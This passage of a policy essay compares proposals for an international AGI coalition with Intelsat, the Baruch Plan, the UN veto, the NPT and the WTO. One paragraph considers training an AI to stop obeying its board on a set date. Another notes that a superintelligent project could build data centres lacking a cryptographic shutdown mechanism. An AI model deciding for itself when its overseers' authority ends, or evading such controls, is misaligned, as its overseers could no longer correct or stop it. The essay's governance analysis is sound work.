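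But the United States did then give up its majority. The definitive agreements capped the American vote at 40%, however much Americans used the system, and COMSAT had stopped managing the network by 1979. A new assembly gave each country one vote, although the board that ran the system still weighted votes by use. As other countries' traffic grew, the American share fell to roughly a quarter by the early 1980s. Membership, which included China from 1977, rose from fewer than 20 countries in 1964 to about 80 in 1973 and more than 140 by 2001, when Intelsat became a private company.

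The Soviet Union had proposed a rival to Intelsat, called Intersputnik, in 1968 and founded it with eight allies in 1971. Intersputnik was formally more democratic, because each member had one vote, but it stayed small. Most governments wanted to connect with the United States and Western Europe, and Intelsat could offer that.

### What an AGI project would lack

| What helped Intelsat to widen | Satellites | AGI |
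|---|---|---|
| Founders gained from new members | Every country with a ground station added traffic | New members bring customers and money, but their votes dilute the founders' |
| The United States needed outsiders | It needed ground stations abroad, and radio frequencies that countries allotted by one vote each | It needs chips and machines from a few allies, mostly before AGI |
| Everyone expected the American lead to shrink | Europe counted on bargaining from a stronger position later | The lead could grow |
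| Coming first did not shut others out | Several countries launched their own systems | The first project might be able to stop all others |
| There was time | More than eight years passed between the two sets of agreements | An intelligence explosion might take months |

Lack of time may be the most serious obstacle to making a coalition global later. MacAskill's draft treaty allows up to five years after AGI for negotiating permanent terms. If AI capability doubled every six months, the project's systems would be about a thousand times as capable after five years as at the start. By contrast, the satellites changed little while governments renegotiated Intelsat.

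How much is at stake also affects whether a leading country keeps its word. American negotiators tried to make the interim period last as long as possible, to get the most from their monopoly. They did this over a telephone and television network, even though the armed forces had their own satellites. With AGI, a president who gave up a majority might be giving up control over every other country's future, or handing that control to someone else.

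The United States kept its promise to give up its majority in 1973 even though its partners hadn't forced it to, which supports the optimists. Europe had no launcher of its own until 1979, so the partners still needed American help to put a communications satellite into orbit. A government may keep an agreement because it values its reputation, or because the people in charge think they should. Forethought also points out that the United States depends on allies for AI chips much more than it did for satellites, which gives them more to bargain with at the start.

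How useful a precedent Intelsat is therefore depends on how AGI develops. If progress is gradual and rivals stay close, the American lead in AI might erode much as the American lead in satellites did, and the coalition would be quite likely to admit more countries. The precedent is weak if one project pulls far ahead, which is the case that most makes people want an international project.

### The Baruch Plan

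Governments have also tried to include every country from the start. In June 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, its delegate Bernard Baruch proposed that a UN authority own or control all dangerous atomic work, starting with uranium mining. The United States would give up its bombs once inspections and penalties were in place. The Soviet Union wanted countries to ban atomic bombs first, destroy existing ones within three months, and set up controls afterwards.

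Each government had good reasons to refuse the other's plan. The American plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory and end its own bomb programme while the United States stayed armed. The Soviet plan would have required the United States to disarm without any means of checking that nobody else was building a bomb. Baruch also insisted that no country could veto the punishment of a violator, and the Soviet Union expected Western countries to outvote it.

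The UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan on 30 December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. *Research note on the UN Charter*, by van der Merwe and Hadshar, incorrectly says that a Soviet veto killed the plan that day. But the commission's approval meant little without Soviet cooperation. The Soviet Union used its veto in the Security Council in June 1948 and tested a bomb fourteen months later.

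The International Atomic Energy Agency, which opened in 1957, had a much narrower role than the body envisioned eleven years earlier, which would have owned the technology. The agency promotes civilian nuclear power and inspects some users' nuclear material, but it does not run the world's mines and reactors, and it could not take bombs away from the three countries that already had them.

An agreement on AGI that included both leading powers would run into the same problem of who goes first. Either China admits inspectors while the United States keeps its lead, or the United States stops development before it can check on China. A coalition of democracies can start without solving this problem, but would have to solve it before becoming global. By then the coalition's lead might be larger, which would give China more to fear from admitting inspectors first.

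### The veto and the promise of 1945

The UN's founders did get the great powers to join, but had to give them a veto in return. James (2024) shows in *The San Francisco Conference and the Evitable UN Vetoes* that American, British, Chinese and Soviet leaders all wanted a veto in nearly all cases, though Stalin is often blamed for it. They argued mainly over whether a country had to abstain when it was a party to the dispute. President Truman wrote that the US Senate would not have approved the Charter without a veto.

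When smaller countries objected to the veto at the San Francisco conference, Senator Tom Connally ripped up a copy of the draft charter. He told them they could go home and say they had defeated the veto, but they could also say, "We tore up the charter!" The committee accepted the veto by 30 votes to 2, with 15 abstentions, and the US Senate then approved the Charter by 89 votes to 2.

James's title calls the vetoes "evitable" because much about them could have turned out differently. France nearly declined a permanent seat, and President Roosevelt considered one for Brazil. James thinks only the American, Soviet and British vetoes were indispensable. Countries also disagreed about what the vetoes should cover. Herbert Evatt, the Australian delegate, accepted that the countries doing the fighting should have a veto over fighting. "What we object to is a veto on a talking match," he said.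 The Soviet Union had demanded a veto over discussion until Stalin gave way in June 1945, and no permanent member can now stop the Council from discussing a dispute.

This suggests that the United States and China would insist on being able to block any order to stop their own AI work. It is less certain that they would need a veto over an investigation or over publishing its findings.

The smaller countries were also promised a later review of the rules, which Finkelstein, in *Reviewing the United Nations Charter*, traces to their resentment of "permanent inferiority" in the Security Council. Under Article 109 of the Charter, if no review conference had met by the General Assembly's tenth session, the Assembly had to consider calling one. In 1955 it agreed to hold one at "an appropriate time", but the conference has never taken place. According to Bellion-Jourdan (2026), in *Negotiation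 Process-Design Is Key for Article 109 UN Charter Review*, a committee met to choose the time, repeatedly decided that it had not yet come, and stopped meeting in the late 1960s.

Bellion-Jourdan, who advises the chairs of UN negotiations, thinks better preparation could still make a conference possible. He may be right, but the main obstacle would remain, because any change to the Charter needs ratification by all five permanent members. The countries with vetoes can therefore keep them by doing nothing. By contrast, Intelsat's founders required the United States to hold Intelsat's conference, even though it was the country with the most to lose.

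The two histories also show that membership can grow without control being shared more widely. The UN has grown from 51 members to 193, but the same five Security Council seats still carry a veto. Members enlarged the council from eleven seats to fifteen in 1965, but the new seats came without a veto. Intelsat widened both membership and control. An AGI coalition that invited every country to join but kept its voting rule would end up like the UN, with many more members but control still held by a few.

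### A date on which the coalition ends

Forethought wants the governments running an AGI project to agree that its rules will last only a fixed time. It argues that nobody knows how to design a good government for a world with superintelligence, and that people will do it better after more thought and with AI's help. This is a persuasive reason not to settle everything now, but it would be difficult to make those in charge give up control when the time is up.

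MacAskill's draft, in Forethought's plan, requires "definitive arrangements" by the deadline but does not specify who would negotiate them, how they would vote, or what would happen if they failed. If the old terms continued by default, as Intelsat's did, the United States could keep its 52% of the votes by not agreeing to anything. Letting the treaty lapse might be worse. The partners would lose their legal say along with the voting rules, but the United States would lose nothing that mattered, because half of the data centres would still be on its soil, with the AI running in them.

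Founders could try to build the deadline into the hardware. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) describes a mechanism they could adapt. Several countries each hold a cryptographic key and regularly send signed messages to the data centres, which run only as long as enough messages arrive. The founders could program the centres to require messages from a hundred countries instead of six after the deadline. This should work while the project depends on those data centres. But a project with superintelligence could probably design new chips and build factories and data centres that lack the mechanism, and it would have years to do it.

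Members could also use the AI itself as an enforcer, by training it to stop taking the board's orders on the day the treaty ended. But the board would have plenty of chances to retrain it before then, and people who worry about losing control of AI will not be keen on a system that decides for itself when its owners' authority has ended.

It would be safer to set the date before AGI, while the United States still needs Dutch chipmaking machines and Korean memory chips. The change could also be automatic. Intelsat's founders lost voting share whenever a new country joined, without needing a new agreement each time. An AGI project could similarly transfer a few percentage points of the vote to outsiders each year, or each time a model passed a capability test. American negotiators would resist this much harder than a vague promise about 2045, which suggests it would be worth much more. A promise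 that takes effect after AGI is still better than none, but other governments should not give up much for it.

### A month to write the rules

MacAskill also proposes leaving the main decisions until an intelligence explosion is about to begin. Governments would define a threshold in advance, using measures such as AI benchmarks and investment, and a panel of experts would judge when AI had crossed it. The United States would promise beforehand to pause frontier development for one month when that happened and hold a convention. Any country could send delegates if it also verifiably paused and did not try to steal model weights.

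The delegates would draft treaties on the issues AI was about to make urgent. MacAskill's list includes limits on AI itself, new weapons, resources in space, the rights of digital minds, and how to protect democracy once machines can replace soldiers and police. He thinks politicians would find it easier to act on a single announced moment than on a gradual acceleration. By then the danger would be more obvious, and delegates would have much better AI to advise them. The United States would probably still have the final say over the treaty texts.

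The panel would come under heavy pressure. Companies would be close to building their most valuable product, and the government that had to pause would presumably have helped choose the panel's experts. The experts would also have to recognise the threshold in time. When Dario Amodei argued in September 2026 that AI had already begun to speed up its own development, nobody called a convention.

A month is also very short. The San Francisco conference took two months, even though most of the work was done before delegates arrived. Van der Merwe and Hadshar report that one American subcommittee met 45 times over nine months to prepare a first draft, and that by the end of 1943 the Americans had a text with all the basic features of the Charter. The convention would have to cover far more subjects in half the time. AI could speed up the drafting, but ministers would still have to consult their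 governments. Realistically, delegates could only amend treaties drafted years earlier, and in 1945 the United States and Britain had done most of that drafting.

Recent estimates put China between two and nine months behind the United States, so a one-month pause would use up between a ninth and a half of the American lead if Chinese developers kept working. MacAskill accepts that the plan suits an intelligence explosion lasting months or a few years. If capability doubled every two weeks, a country that cheated would quadruple its capability during the pause, and the convention might open after the important decisions had been made.

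The greatest problem is that once the convention closes, the United States resumes development, pulls further ahead, and can ignore whatever it signed. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) concedes that it is unclear whether enforcement would work. MacAskill replies that American leaders might keep the agreements anyway, since they would be giving up little compared with what they would gain from AI. He also suggests that AI researchers could form a union whose members would work past the threshold only if the United States kept its promise to pause. But the threshold is the point when AI is taking over their work, so their threat to strike would lose force as employers stopped needing them.

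Finally, the treaties could require further development to go through an international project. Delegates would then have less than a month to decide which countries voted in that project. Still, if governments knew the convention was coming, they would have a reason to prepare drafts now, which would take little effort and would also help in any other sudden crisis.

### Shares instead of seats

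Bostrom's own proposal, *open global investment*, tries to avoid the argument over which governments should vote. Private companies would keep developing AGI, and people, pension funds and governments worldwide would buy shares in them. The country where a company was based, most likely the United States, would regulate it for safety and promise not to nationalise it, tax it punitively or force foreigners to sell their shares. Bostrom considers the present situation a rough approximation of this.

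The proposal depends on self-interest. A Chinese official or a Gulf investment fund with a large holding in an American company would profit if that company built AGI, and so would have less reason to sabotage it. Wealthy and powerful Americans would own shares too, and would lose money if their government seized the company. Property law is old and well tested, whereas nobody has run an AGI treaty. This arrangement could start sooner than any other that gives foreigners a stake.

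Bostrom argues that it would be fairer than a project run by the US government alone. He uses the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. He estimates that the world's share ownership scores about 0.90 to 0.92, while a national project that belonged equally to all Americans would score 0.96. He doesn't make the same comparison with a coalition of democracies, but the nine founding countries of MacAskill's project have 9.3% of the world's people, so a project that belonged equally to all those people would score 0.91. By this measure, a coalition would be about as unequal as the stock market. They leave out different people, since a rich Nigerian could buy shares but a poor American might own none.

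Owning shares does not guarantee much influence. In Bostrom's illustration, ordinary shares carry one vote each, while a special class, which founders might reserve for "key parties", carries a thousand. If 1% of the shares were in the special class, they would carry 91% of the votes, so foreign investors could own nearly the whole company and still be outvoted on every decision.

Even with a majority of the votes, foreign investors could not overrule the host government. Anthropic's shareholders, for example, could not have reversed the US order that made the company suspend two of its models in June 2026. Bostrom notes that the US government can already cap foreign ownership of defence contractors and restrict foreign investors' votes and access to information. It would have stronger reasons to do so with an AGI company, and would be more tempted to seize the company as its value grew.

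The protections Bostrom suggests, including data centres abroad and cryptographic keys, are close to the safeguards in MacAskill's plan, and Washington would probably resist them for the same reasons. Bostrom admits that rivals would not abandon their own AI programmes in return for shares, and he intends the arrangement to last only until superintelligence is developed.

So open investment doesn't really avoid the choice. It leaves decisions with the host government and offers everyone else a share of the profits. A country that expects never to get a meaningful vote could sensibly want that, and it could also buy shares while campaigning for a better arrangement.

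### Inspection by everyone, development by a few

The most promising way to have both a coalition and a global body is for a small group of countries to build AGI while a body open to every country inspects their work, along with everyone else's data centres. This fits Jordan Ryan's argument for inclusion, which is strongest for testing and release. It would also require less from the United States than a global project would, because foreigners would check its AI without owning or directing it.

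The nuclear non-proliferation treaty, which allows five countries to have nuclear weapons, is the obvious precedent. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, credits the non-proliferation treaty with keeping the number of nuclear states down, but notes that India, Pakistan and Israel built weapons without signing it and that North Korea did so after leaving. Four failures in half a century is a good record for nuclear weapons, but it would be a terrible one for superintelligence if a single uncontrolled system could do irreversible harm.

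The nuclear precedent is also worse because the treaty requires inspections only in the countries without weapons. The five with weapons admit inspectors only to sites they choose to offer. These five promised to negotiate towards disarmament, but they still had their weapons in 1995, when the treaty's initial 25-year term ended and the other members agreed to make it permanent. Under a similar arrangement for AI, inspectors would check countries like Brazil closely but not the most dangerous laboratory in the world. To avoid this, inspectors would have to be inside the development club's own data centres from the first day.

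Scher and colleagues think superintelligence is too dangerous for anyone to build yet, and people who agree would reject the club altogether. If they are right about the danger, monitoring the club carefully would not prevent a disaster. The split makes sense for people who think a cautious project could succeed and want outsiders to be able to check whether it is being cautious.

Deciding what inspectors should look for is also harder with AI than with uranium. Countries outside the coalition would more readily accept a ban on only the most dangerous abilities, such as the ban on automated AI research in MacAskill's draft. But inspectors would then have to judge what each model could do, and Forethought is unsure whether such a narrow ban is technically feasible.

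If inspectors can only report an alarming finding, the coalition decides whether to stop. If the inspection body can order a halt, its members need a voting rule, which reopens the dispute over how to weigh small states against large populations and who should have a veto.

The World Trade Organization solved part of this problem. Since 1995 its judges' rulings have taken effect unless every member agrees to reject them, so a country that loses a case cannot block the result alone. An AI body could copy this rule, so that a finding of serious danger would stop a training run by default unless members voted by a large majority to let it continue. But the United States came to dislike the trade judges' rulings and blocked the appointment of new judges, and since December 2019 the organisation has had too few to hear appeals. Members of a development club could obstruct inspections in a similar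 way if they had to approve the inspectors' appointments or paid most of the inspectors' salaries.

The best that other countries could get at first may be Evatt's distinction, under which a veto applies to orders but not to investigating and publishing. The Dutch and South Korean governments would then learn from a public finding that something was wrong while their chipmaking machines and memory chips still gave them some influence over what happened next, although the finding would not stop an American training run.
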